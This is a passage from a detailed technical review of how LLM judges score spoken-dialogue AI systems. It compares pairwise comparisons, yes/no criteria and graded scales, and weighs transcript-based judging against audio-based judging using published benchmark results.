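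Small Elo updates (K = 4) limit the effect of careless votes, but they also keep ratings close to 1000. The human ratings range from 938 to 1049, which implies that the best system would beat the worst only 65% of the time. The rating of AnyGPT, the lowest-rated system, was probably still falling after its 179 human comparisons. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results. A Bradley–Terry model is better for a finished set of comparisons because it estimates all the systems' strengths from all the results at once.

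### Where the two rankings agree

The next table shows the top seven entries by human Elo rating, along with the scores human raters gave them on the criteria. The remaining four entries hold the same positions in both rankings.

| Entry | Elo rating | Criteria score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1049 | 71.9 |
| Doubao | 1037 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1034 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1030 | 77.4 |
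| Recorded human answers | 1006 | 63.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1001 | 70.8 |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 993 | 68.7 |

Across all 11 entries, Spearman's ρ between the two human rankings is 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 for the three audio judges. Individual raters were also fairly consistent. When the same rater had judged a pair in both forms, Du and colleagues checked whether the chosen winner also had the higher criteria total. After they removed pairs with equal totals, kappa ranged from 0.59 for humans to 0.68 for GPT-4o Realtime.

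Yet the two rankings put different systems first. GPT-4o Realtime is first on the criteria but fourth in the comparisons, where it trails Step-Audio-Chat by only 19 Elo points, a gap that predicts 53 losses in 100 comparisons between them. Du and colleagues conclude that neither method separates systems reliably unless the gap is large, and that collecting more comparisons between closely matched systems did little to show which was better. They also have fewer than 30 human comparisons per pair of systems on average. Even 100 would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on a win rate near 50%.

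The choice of scoring form had a larger effect on how well the audio judges agreed with people. The figures below are system-level correlations with the human ranking on the dialogues about meaning.

| Judge | Comparisons | Yes/no criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Ten of the eleven judges that worked from annotated transcripts also did better with criteria. Du and colleagues attribute this to explicit criteria leaving less room for interpretation. That may be right, but the test also favours criteria in other ways. Scoring a response with criteria yields seven to nine decisions, while a comparison yields one, so random errors are more likely to cancel out with criteria. Human raters also received pairs of systems with similar ratings, which makes their comparisons hard by design.

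The evidence is less clear for single responses. The paper's main text reports higher agreement between judges and humans on yes/no criteria, but an appendix reports lower agreement on criteria than on comparisons, including among the human raters. The advantage of criteria is therefore well supported only for ranking systems.

Another of their warnings about comparisons is weaker than it looks. Du and colleagues estimate how often a judge and a human would pick the same winner from two win rates, p_H for the human and p_L for the judge:

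p_H × p_L + (1 − p_H)(1 − p_L)

Few pairs of systems exceed 0.75 on this measure, but the formula treats the human's and the judge's choices as independent. If both prefer one system 70% of the time, the result is 0.58 even if they agree on every item. To reach 0.75, both would have to prefer the same system about 85% of the time, which is rare when the systems are close.

### Why did recorded human answers come seventh?

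Human raters gave the recorded human answers 63.0 on the criteria, lower than six models. The gap was largest on the dialogues about meaning, where the human answers scored 63.9 and GPT-4o Realtime scored 88.6. On the dialogues with background sound, the human answers ranked third.

The criteria probably explain some of this. A language model drafted the sample-specific ones, and they resemble a checklist for a thorough written answer. For a version of the barbecue dialogue with thunder in the background, one criterion is offering a contingency plan and another is giving the weather priority in the bullet points. A spoken reply like "Tell them we'll move it indoors if it pours" would be helpful but would lose several points.

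The comparisons suggest that the criteria do not fully explain the human recordings' ranking, since raters who simply picked the better answer still placed them fifth. The human answers were not especially concise either. GPT-4o Realtime, used as a judge, rated 81% of the words in the first human turn as essential, against 99% for its own answers. Ordinary talk contains filler, and some of the people recorded may have given weak answers.

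In the comparisons, the audio judges ranked the human recordings ninth, tenth and last, lower than people did. On the yes/no criteria, they ranked them eighth or ninth, much closer to the human raters' ranking of seventh. Using a fixed list of criteria seems to have reduced these judges' preference for answers from models.

Developers can use this to check their own criteria. If a person answers a test question well but fails a criterion, the criterion may describe how models usually answer rather than what the user needed.

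### Are comparisons more reliable than graded scores?

Manakul and colleagues found that comparisons were much more accurate than separate grades. They tested a December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio on 200 pairs of recordings from each of three collections of rated speech. In one condition, the model picked the better recording directly. In another, it reasoned about the quality of each recording separately and graded it from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked which recording had the higher grade. Ties counted as half right, so guessing would give 50% in both conditions.

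| Method | English, naturalness | Mandarin, quality in noise | Thai, pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, no examples | 52.8% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Graded scores, best of three set-ups | 55.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| Direct comparison, no examples | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Two human annotators, comparing | 71.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% |

The English pairs should have been easy, because their average human ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The judge's grades typically differed from the human ratings by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

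Ties could account for part of the failure. If the judge gave both responses the same grade in most pairs, its accuracy would stay near 50% even if it was right about the rest. For ties alone to reduce 70.5% to the 52.8% in the first row, it would have had to grade about 86% of the English pairs equally. That is possible for a judge that gives nearly everything a 4, but Manakul and colleagues don't report how often grades tied. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scoring language learners' speech, also describes coarse grades and frequent ties. The evidence it cites for comparisons comes from essays and other text.

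These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. Manakul and colleagues compared comparisons with overall grades and tested no yes/no criteria, while MTalk-Bench has no overall grades, so criteria could outperform comparisons and comparisons could still outperform overall grades. Manakul and colleagues also counted correct choices between individual recordings with clear differences, judged purely on sound, whereas Du and colleagues correlated rankings of whole systems, many of them nearly equal. Neither study shows that comparisons give better content scores than a well-described five-point scale.

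More recent work supports explicit criteria but does not compare them with other forms of scoring. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, six judges checked responses against written criteria and agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants among several speakers, the judge agreed with people on 82.6% of pass/fail decisions, while people agreed with each other on 79.3%. But the annotators could see the judge's written evidence, which may have biased them towards its verdict.

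Language model judges from 2026 also do well on closed questions. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested, for example, whether judges could tell if one speaker in a recorded conversation had granted the other's request. Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five human experts in 89.3% of 140 cases, and Sonnet 5 did so in 85.0%. No published study appears to have tested graded scores, yes/no criteria and comparisons on the same spoken answers with judges this recent.

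### One set of answers, three ways of judging

In *The Voice Behind the Words* (March 2026), Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues used best–worst choices, rather than yes/no criteria, to study whether speech models give less helpful answers to people with certain accents. They used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six English accents, with male and female voices, and collected 2,880 answers from three models. Gemini 3 Flash then judged the text of the answers with no information about the speaker's voice.

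For the best–worst choices, the judge saw the answers to all six accents together and picked the best and the worst. Each choice ranks 9 of the 15 possible pairs, so this method needs fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Eighteen people did a similar task with four answers at a time. The table gives the results for helpfulness. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if accent had no effect.

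| Form | Amount judged | Effect of accent |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, 1–5 | 2,880 answers | None detected (p = 0.33) |
| Comparisons in both orders | 1,350 pairs | Eastern European: 142 wins, 192 losses (p = 0.007) |
| Best and worst of six | 238 groups | None detected (p > 0.37) |
| Best and worst of four, human raters | 420 trials | Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) below US English |

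The graded scores clustered at 3, which made small differences hard to detect. They still showed a gap for one model, LFM2-Audio, whose average scores for the best- and worst-served accents differed by 0.59 points. Pooling the scores from all three models hid this gap.

The comparisons detected a disadvantage that the human raters later confirmed, which is the best evidence here that comparisons are more sensitive. But the result is less certain than p = 0.007 suggests. The 1,350 pairs come from 90 groups of six answers, so each answer appears in five comparisons and the outcomes are not independent. The Eastern European accent was also the lowest of six, and multiplying the p-value by six to allow for that gives 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

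The null result from the judge's best–worst choices is harder to explain. Choosing among six answers may be harder than choosing between two. The statistical tests also differed. The best–worst analysis compared each accent with US English, while the test on pairwise comparisons counted results against all opponents. On the 44 groups that both had judged, human raters and Gemini picked the same worst answer 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the judge detected some of what people noticed, but less clearly.

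The extra sensitivity was expensive. Grading the 540 answers in those 90 groups takes 540 calls, while the swapped comparisons took 2,700.

### Sensitivity to the wrong differences

Comparisons can also magnify differences that should not count. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recordings altered in one property at a time. When a clip was made six decibels louder, all five judges that could make comparisons favoured it, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. Graded scores showed no consistent effect. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical grades but preferred the louder one when comparing them.

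In a second experiment, more directly relevant to content and style, Huo and colleagues synthesised pairs of sentences in the same voice. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, but one was concise and the other more elaborate. In comparisons, the judges preferred the elaborate version at a rate of 0.707. The rate for human listeners was 0.547, which could not be distinguished from chance. Graded scores again showed no consistent advantage for the elaborate version, and a judge's grades for the two clips did little to predict which one it would prefer.

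This bias is unhelpful for voice assistants, because a good spoken answer is usually the plainer one. These judges rated speech quality, so a text judge with a style rubric might behave differently. Graded scores can be biased too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour certain score levels because of their position in the rubric. Still, a developer who sees a clear winner in comparisons and no difference in grades shouldn't assume that the comparisons are right. Listening to twenty of the disputed pairs would show whether the winner is better or just fuller and louder.

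### Matching the form to the decision

For content, yes/no criteria are the best-supported choice when a developer can say beforehand what a good answer must contain. The faults in the barbecue example can be avoided by deducting one point for each mistake and giving no marks on other criteria to an answer that fails an essential one. A fluent answer with the wrong date would then get no marks for grammar. Open requests, such as how to cheer up a friend, don't suit a checklist, so a graded scale with a description of each level is more practical.

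Style needs fewer criteria, and the same ones can serve every question, because each fault named in the style scale above can become a yes/no check. These checks won't distinguish between two answers that both pass. Comparing answers directly tests which of two prompts produces more natural wording.

A team can reduce the number of judge calls by using yes/no criteria to find the best two systems and then comparing only those. With six candidate systems and 200 test questions, checking every answer against the criteria takes 1,200 calls, and comparing the best two systems in both orders takes another 400. Comparing all six with one another would take 6,000. With 200 questions, the final comparison has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a result of 54 to 46 would not show which system is better, and the team could reasonably choose based on price or response time.

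## Giving the judge a transcript

Most published evaluations give the judge a speech recogniser's transcript of the spoken answer, along with the text of the user's request. This method is cheap and works with any strong language model, even one that doesn't accept audio. But the judge grades the transcript, which can be better or worse than what the user heard.

### What a transcript drops and adds

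The examples in this table are illustrative.

| In the recording | In the transcript | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds bored while comforting someone | The comforting words | None |
| Long gaps break up the sentences | The same words without the gaps | None |
| The voice mispronounces "ibuprofen", but the recogniser guesses it | "ibuprofen" | Too high |
| The voice clearly says "fifteen", but the recogniser writes "fifty" | The wrong number | Too low |
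| The voice stops halfway through the answer | Half an answer | Lower, as it should be |
| The voice reads out a numbered list | Possibly ordinary sentences | Style score may be too high |

Speech recognisers favour words that are likely in context, so they often transcribe a slurred or mispronounced word as the intended one. Listeners also use context to work out unclear words, but they may fail on a drug name or a street address, where the exact word matters most.

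Gaps between words are a problem in systems that start speaking early. Fang and colleagues tested two chains that sent text to the synthesiser a few words at a time, as the language model wrote it. The speech had pauses between words and slowed sharply. A transcript doesn't show this, so they measured speech rate separately, in words per second.

The recogniser can also get the user's request wrong, and a judge that reads the wrong question may mark a good answer as irrelevant. Developers who made their spoken test questions from written ones can avoid this by giving the judge the original wording, but that wording doesn't convey the user's tone. "I got the job" reads as good news even if the user sounds miserable, so a text judge would probably reward a cheerful reply.

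Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, describe a case where leaving out the sound reversed the verdict. A user asked for the alphabet in the deep, authoritative voice of a film-trailer narrator. One system did this well. The other recited the letters in a robotic voice but added a line about how letters would never be the same. The human annotator preferred the first response, but a text judge preferred the second, which is livelier as text.

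### The same answers as text and as speech

Scoring both a model's written text and a transcript of its speech can show where it loses points. Fang and colleagues did this for LLaMA-Omni and three other systems in 2024, using GPT-4o as the judge with the single-score prompt described earlier. They used Orca, a commercial speech synthesiser, to read out the written answers of SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio.

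| System | Score as text | Score as transcribed speech | Fall | Word error rate, % | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN + Orca | 3.44 | 3.40 | 0.04 | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2-Audio + Orca | 3.47 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 6.77 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.99 | 3.47 | 0.52 | 10.82 | 3.93 |
| SpeechGPT | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.79 | 45.00 | 3.90 |

Each system's two scores start from the same written answers, so weak knowledge or poor wording can't explain the fall. LLaMA-Omni's lead over the next-best system shrinks from 0.52 to 0.07, or about 14 points over 199 questions. Someone trying to improve LLaMA-Omni should probably start with the speech decoder, the part that produces the sound, rather than the language model. Fang and colleagues point to the same part, which they trained on only about 1,000 hours of speech. The two systems with the largest falls also sound the most natural, so the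 naturalness scores don't reveal the problem.

Scores fall more for models with higher word error rates, but not in proportion. LLaMA-Omni loses 0.048 points for each percentage point of word error, while SpeechGPT loses 0.018. SpeechGPT's answers were already weaker, so garbling them may have lowered their scores less. Word error rate also counts all words equally, although losing "not" can reverse an answer and losing "the" rarely matters. An average of 10.82% could mean that about one word in nine is wrong in every answer, or that most answers are fine and a few are unintelligible.

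Even within one system, word error rate can improve while the judge's score worsens. When Fang and colleagues made LLaMA-Omni synthesise speech in longer pieces, its word error rate improved slightly, but the judge's score fell slightly.

The table doesn't show which mistakes come from the synthesiser and which from the recogniser. Whisper-large-v3 produced the transcripts used for both the judge's scores and the word error rate, so if it mistranscribes a clearly spoken word, both get worse. Fang and colleagues blame both the synthesis and the recognition.

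The Orca systems provide a partial check on how much of the error comes from Whisper. With SALMONN's answers, Orca and Whisper together produced an error rate of 3.78%, so Whisper is unlikely to account for most of LLaMA-Omni's 10.82% unless it transcribes that voice unusually badly. With Qwen2-Audio's answers, the same synthesiser and recogniser produced a rate of 6.77%, probably because those answers contain lists and symbols that are awkward to read aloud. A recogniser may also write "three" where the original has "3", and a simple word count treats this as an error even though the speech was correct.

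To locate the fault, a developer can transcribe the speech with a second recogniser. If the two transcripts differ, at least one is wrong, and someone can listen to that passage. The developer can also have a reliable synthesiser read the same written answers. If the score recovers, the original synthesiser was at fault. It also helps to look at the largest individual falls in score first, because an average fall of half a point could come from an eighth of the answers dropping by four points each.

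Qwen2-Audio scores 0.03 higher than SALMONN as text and 0.02 lower as speech, but these differences are too small to show that their ranking changed.

### Writing the sound into the text

Developers can also keep the text judge and add what the transcript left out, for example by writing "[laughs]" where the speaker laughs. Du and colleagues tried this on MTalk-Bench in 2025. Some judges heard the recordings, while others read transcripts with tags for vocal cues and background sounds. For these non-verbal cues, the judges' correlation with human rankings dropped to near zero on raw audio but was often above 0.85 with annotated transcripts.

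"Near zero" describes the worst case on raw audio. The figures below are Spearman correlations recalculated from the 11 entries' scores in the benchmark's main results.

| Audio judge | Vocal cues, comparisons | Vocal cues, yes/no criteria | Background sound, comparisons | Background sound, yes/no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
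| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

With only 11 entries, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 before it differs reliably from zero, so the exact values mean little. Still, the audio judges did much better on background sound when they had explicit criteria. They may have improved without hearing the thunder or the traffic, because the criteria also cover relevance and grammar, and a system that does badly on those will rank low whatever the judge hears.

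The main objection to the annotated transcripts is that the tags already contain much of the answer. Once someone has written "laughs" beside a response, the hard part of judging it is done, and the judge only has to decide whether laughter was appropriate. The high correlations therefore show that language models can reason about described sounds, but not that automatic evaluation can work without a listener.

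This objection is weaker for tags on the user's side of the dialogue. MTalk-Bench added the background sounds, such as thunder, so their locations were already known. Giving the judge these tags is like giving it a reference answer, and the same tags work for every system under test. Tags on the responses require new work for each system, because a person or a program has to describe its recordings.

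The judges of the annotated transcripts included text models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, that didn't judge the recordings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better reasoning rather than from the tags. Giving the same judge the same transcripts with and without the tags would measure what the tags add.

Audio judges have not clearly overcome this weakness since then. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 5,175 pairs of recordings covering speaking style, rate, emphasis, and the speaker's age and gender. The judges were 32 percentage points behind people on average and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie.

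### How TRACE describes a recording

Chandra and colleagues replace the human annotator with inexpensive programs. Their method, TRACE, runs these programs on each response and writes the results to a structured text file, which a language model then judges. One example response in their paper repeats a sentence and then says it in reverse order.

| Signal | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 transcript | The 26 words of the response |
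| Scores for nine emotion labels | Neutral 1.0, all others 0 |
| Similarity to 16 English accents | Highest for US English, at 0.69 |
| Predicted quality from 1 to 5 | Voice signal 4.48, background 4.70, overall 4.31 and 4.20 from two models |
| Pitch | Mean 139 Hz, standard deviation 25 Hz, plus a contour |
| Loudness | −18.8 LUFS, a standard loudness unit, plus variation and a contour |
| Speaking rate | 170 words per minute, or 206 without pauses |

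The two speaking rates imply that pauses take up about 18% of the recording, but they don't show the judge whether the pauses fall between sentences or in the middle of a phrase. The pitch contour has 20 points for about nine seconds of speech, or about one every half second, which is too coarse to show which word the speaker stressed.

The judge receives the user's request and the files for two responses. It gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery, with a reason for each. Voice quality covers naturalness, mispronounced words, and faults such as pops and echoes. The delivery verdict depends on whether the tone suits the user's mood and follows any instruction about how to speak. Each verdict is "first", "second", "both good" or "both bad". A fixed rule, rather than the judge, determines the overall verdict from these three.

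Chandra and colleagues use a different rule for each of their two test sets. For SpeakBench, which Manakul and colleagues released with AudioJudge, the response with better content wins. Delivery breaks ties in content, and voice quality breaks any that remain. If the responses are still tied, the overall verdict is the same as the content verdict.

S2S-Arena, an earlier collection of paired spoken responses, puts more weight on delivery. Its rule writes each verdict as a pair of numbers, one for each response:

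- First: (1, 0)
- Second: (0, 1)
- Both good: (1, 1)
- Both bad: (0, 0)

The rule compares the content and delivery pairs and keeps the lower number in each position. If the first response has better content but both voices are emotionally wrong, the pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the result is (0, 0), or "both bad". Voice quality matters only when content and delivery are both good.

This rule can give a verdict of "both bad" even when both responses are acceptable. If the first has better content and the second has better delivery, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) also give (0, 0). This happens because the coding treats the loser on each dimension as unacceptable, although Chandra and colleagues also allow a winner to be the better of two acceptable responses. A developer who copies the rule should record acceptability separately from preference.

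### The human labels behind TRACE

Chandra and colleagues relabelled both test sets because the original labels did little to test whether a judge understood sound. Without hearing the audio, a text judge using Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original SpeakBench labels 59.8% of the time, while an audio judge using the same model matched them 51.4% of the time. On S2S-Arena, the text judge matched 78.8% of the original labels and the audio judge 78.6%.

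In the new protocol, annotators compare two responses on content, voice quality and delivery, then give an overall verdict. For each dimension, they first decide whether each response is acceptable. If only one is acceptable, it wins. If both are, they pick the better one or choose "both good". An earlier pass collected overall verdicts without mentioning the dimensions. The two sets of verdicts differed on 25% of SpeakBench pairs and 12% of S2S-Arena pairs, though some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency.

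Two students, both native English speakers, each labelled one full test set, so most labels reflect one person's opinion. A second rating of a random sample gives some idea of how much another person would agree. The agreement percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 and 60 pairs, which would make them uncertain by more than ten points either way.

### Does the summary help?

The table shows how often each judge, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the new human labels. The last row for each test set shows the score for always answering "both bad", calculated from the published label counts.

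| Test set | Judge | Content, % | Voice quality, % | Delivery, % | Overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, 497 pairs | Audio judge | 62.5 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 61.1 |
| | Text judge, transcript only | 60.4 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 62.7 |
| | TRACE | 63.2 | 50.4 | 39.6 | 68.6 |
| | Second human rating | 76.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| | Always "both bad" | 17.3 | 14.3 | 77.1 | 17.1 |
| S2S-Arena, 314 pairs | Audio judge | 58.9 | 52.5 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
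| | Text judge, transcript only | 57.0 | 55.1 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| | TRACE | 58.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| | Second human rating | 73.3 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| | Always "both bad" | 25.5 | 4.5 | 55.1 | 57.6 |

The best evidence for TRACE is its overall result on SpeakBench, where it beats the transcript-only judge by 5.9 points (p = 0.02). A judge that always gave the same answer would do badly on that benchmark.

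Human annotators rated both deliveries bad in most pairs, so always answering "both bad" beats TRACE on delivery in both test sets. It also narrowly beats TRACE overall on S2S-Arena. The paper's random-guess baseline of 25% therefore makes the delivery results look more impressive than they are. A judge that always answered "both bad" would score well but be useless for choosing between responses, so accuracy is a poor measure when one label is so common.

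On S2S-Arena, TRACE improves mainly by picking fewer winners when both responses are bad. It picks a winner in 48.6% of those cases, compared with 73.5% for the text judge and 70.7% for the audio judge. But when there is a real winner, TRACE picks the right one 73.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the text judge and 86.7% for the audio judge. A team choosing between two decent assistants might therefore do better with the plain transcript.

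The gain on S2S-Arena depends on the emotion classifier. Removing it lowers the overall result from 57.0% to 42.4%, below the transcript-only judge, while removing any other single group of signals raises the result slightly. One possible explanation is that the classifier labels many responses neutral, which leads the judge to mark their delivery as bad, and that verdict is usually correct on this test set. On SpeakBench, removing the classifier improves the delivery verdicts from 39.6% to 46.2%. Chandra and colleagues warn that changes of about three points may be random, but both changes from removing the classifier are larger.

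TRACE also depends on its programs being right. If the emotion classifier mistakes calm for sadness, the language model has no recording to check the label against and may simply copy it into its verdict. Chandra and colleagues tested only English, where accents and norms of expression already vary a good deal.

Judging 497 SpeakBench pairs with GPT-4o cost $12.53 for the audio judge, $4.16 for TRACE and $2.76 for the transcript-only judge. Audio input accounted for $10.95 of the audio judge's bill. TRACE needed about an hour on a rented graphics processor, which cost 42 cents. These sums are small, but they add up if a team repeats the evaluation after every change to its assistant.

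The extra signals hardly matter for content scores. The transcript-only judge was within three points of TRACE on content in both test sets, and slightly ahead with GPT-4o. TRACE's overall advantage on SpeakBench also shrank to 1.5 points with GPT-4o, or about seven more correct verdicts for an extra $1.40. Both judge models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with models from late 2026.

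## Having the judge listen to the speech

To have an audio judge grade delivery, the developer sends the instructions and rubric as text and attaches the recording to the same request. The judge replies in text, so the script that collects the scores doesn't need to change. The delivery score is useful only if it depends on the sound, but tests from 2026 show that it often depends on something else.

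### Why delivery needs its own score

*InteractiveOmni* reports these average scores, from 1 to 5, for four models in spoken conversations.

| Model | Content | Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 2.96 | 4.19 | 3.58 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.37 | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| InteractiveOmni-4B | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| InteractiveOmni-8B | 3.89 | 4.16 | 4.03 |

Of the four models, Qwen2.5-Omni scores lowest on content and highest on speech, but its average score doesn't show this. The gap is even wider in conversations that call for emotional expression, where it scores 2.59 on content and 4.13 on speech. Across the four models, speech scores span only a quarter of a point and content scores span almost a full point, so ranking the models by average gives the same order as ranking them by content.

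Judges are also less dependable on sound than on content. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *WavAlign* that automatic scores matched human ratings more closely for content than for sound, and more consistently across repeated samples. They therefore used such scores to train only the written part of a model's output. If a judge gives one overall score, a developer can't separate its mistakes about the voice from its assessment of the words.

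Manakul and colleagues use three separate prompts in AudioJudge, one for the words, one for expression, such as tone and rhythm, and one for technical quality, such as clarity and background noise. Each prompt tells the judge to ignore what the other two cover, and the prompt for words tells it to act as if it were reading a transcript. Another prompt, for overall comparisons, warns that a speaker who says they are excited in a flat voice should lose to one who sounds excited. That warning is worth copying, because a judge that relies on the words would reward the speaker for claiming to be excited.

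### How StyleSet grades a performance

Chiang and colleagues built StyleSet in 2025 to test whether audio judges can grade delivery. It has two tasks with 20 items each. In the speaking-instruction task, a model has to say a given sentence in a given way. For example, it has to say "Oh, great. Because that's exactly what we needed right now—another disaster." sarcastically and fairly fast, drawing out "Oh", stressing "exactly" and pausing before "another disaster".

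In the role-play task, one model plays both people in a scene, such as a couple on the evening before one of them leaves for the army. The researchers put two seconds of silence between turns and kept at most one minute of each dialogue. They chose long gaps because some models have only one voice, and quick turns would have sounded like a monologue. The gaps may have made the dialogues sound less realistic.

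Four spoken-dialogue models performed both tasks: GPT-4o-audio, GPT-4o-mini-audio, Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the December 2024 version of GPT-4o-audio. Each judge produced five verdicts per recording, which the researchers combined into one. Four people rated the recordings for each task, following nearly the same instructions as the judges. The prompts describe the levels roughly as follows.

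| Score | Speaking instruction | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong words, whatever the delivery | Refuses, talks nonsense or confuses the roles |
| 2 | Right words, but meets none of the style requirements | Keeps the roles, but the content is poor and unnatural |
| 3 | Fully meets fewer than half of the requirements | Good content, poor delivery |
| 4 | Fully meets more than half, but not all | Good content, somewhat natural delivery |
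| 5 | Meets every requirement | Good content, largely natural delivery |

Under the prompt for speaking instructions, the judge lists the requirements, checks the words, comments on each requirement and then gives a score. Suppose a model says the "disaster" sentence with the right sarcasm, pause and pace, but doesn't draw out "Oh" or stress "exactly". It meets three of five requirements and scores 4. If the sarcasm is missing too, it scores 3, although many listeners would think it had missed the point of the sentence. The scale also has no level for a recording that meets exactly half of the requirements, so a developer who copies it should change level 3 to "half or fewer".

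The role-play scale mixes content with delivery. A moving performance of a badly written dialogue scores 2, and a flat reading of a well-written one scores 3. Chiang and colleagues added a yes-or-no question about whether the dialogue was likely to come from real people, and they call the share of yes answers "realism".

### Agreement with people

The table gives the average Pearson correlation between pairs of raters over the 80 recordings for each task.

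| Pair | Speaking instruction | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| A person and GPT-4o-audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |

On the speaking instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Its result stayed between 0.640 and 0.649 when the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how random the judge's output is. GPT-4o-audio did much worse.

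In the role-play task, both judges' scores correlated with human scores more strongly than one person's scores did with another's, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as good as human evaluators. But the correlation between people was only 0.253, so a judge can exceed it and still predict a person's score badly. The square of 0.253 is 0.06, which means one person's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in another's. The rest comes from taste, inattention and different readings of the scale.

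The comparison also favours the judges, because each judge's score combines five verdicts and each person gave only one. Combining verdicts cancels some of the random error. A fairer rival would be the average of several people. If every pair of people correlates at r, and their scores are equally spread out, one person's correlation with the average of k others is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.253 and k = 3, this gives 0.36 for role-play, compared with 0.319 for Gemini. For the speaking instructions it gives 0.70, compared with 0.640. Three people would therefore probably predict a fourth person's scores better than Gemini does on both tasks. The role-play difference is too small to be sure of, since a single correlation over 80 recordings is uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

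The human ratings are still informative once averaged. People gave recorded actors 4.03 for role-play and the best model 3.39. A team checking a judge on a task like this needs several raters per recording and should compare the judge with their average.

### A good correlation with the wrong scores

StyleSet's role-play averages show how large an offset a correlation can hide.

| Dialogues from | Score: people | Score: Gemini | Score: GPT-4o-audio | Realism: people | Realism: Gemini | Realism: GPT-4o-audio |
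|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actors | 4.03 | 4.65 | 4.32 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 3.39 | 4.34 | 4.04 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 3.29 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Step-Audio | 2.28 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.40 | 3.09 | 3.62 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o-audio scored the four models 0.65 to 1.59 points higher than human judges did, even though its scores correlated with theirs nearly as well as Gemini's did. It gave Step-Audio 3.87, which suggests good content and fairly natural delivery, while people gave it 2.28, which suggests that many of the dialogues failed on content.

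The realism results are worse. GPT-4o-audio rated GPT-4o-mini-audio's dialogues 0.96, almost the same as the recorded actors, while people rated them 0.43. A team using a realism score of 0.9 as its threshold for release would have released this voice. Gemini's scores were too high for the two OpenAI models and too low, close to zero, for the other two. The published correlations cover only the 1–5 scores, so they don't reflect these errors.

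Even the order of the models is uncertain when their scores are close. On the speaking instructions, both judges ranked GPT-4o-mini-audio last, while people ranked it second. But the human averages for the three weaker models were all between 2.15 and 2.39. No one appears to have repeated StyleSet with a judge from 2026.

### Can the judge hear pace and pronunciation?

Overall scores for delivery combine many properties of the sound. Manakul and colleagues tested how well a judge, the December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio, could distinguish some of these properties separately. The judge heard two recordings and had to decide whether a word was pronounced the same way in both, which recording had faster speech, or whether both came from the same speaker. There were 187 pairs for speaking rate and 200 for each of the other tasks, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

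| Set-up | Pronunciation | Speaking rate | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clips, no examples | 46.0% | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Separate clips, four examples | 46.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% |
| Test clips joined, no examples | 66.0% | 54.2% | 64.0% |
| Test clips joined, four examples joined | 66.5% | 55.3% | 70.0% |
| Two human annotators | 69.5% | 77.8% | 83.0% |

With a plain prompt, the judge did no better than chance on pronunciation and speaking rate. The researchers then joined the two clips into one recording, with an audible signal between them. They thought the model might follow one continuous recording better than pieces of audio with text in between. This raised accuracy on pronunciation by 20 points, to near the human level. Adding solved examples to the prompt in the same joined form helped the judge recognise speakers but made little difference to the other tasks.

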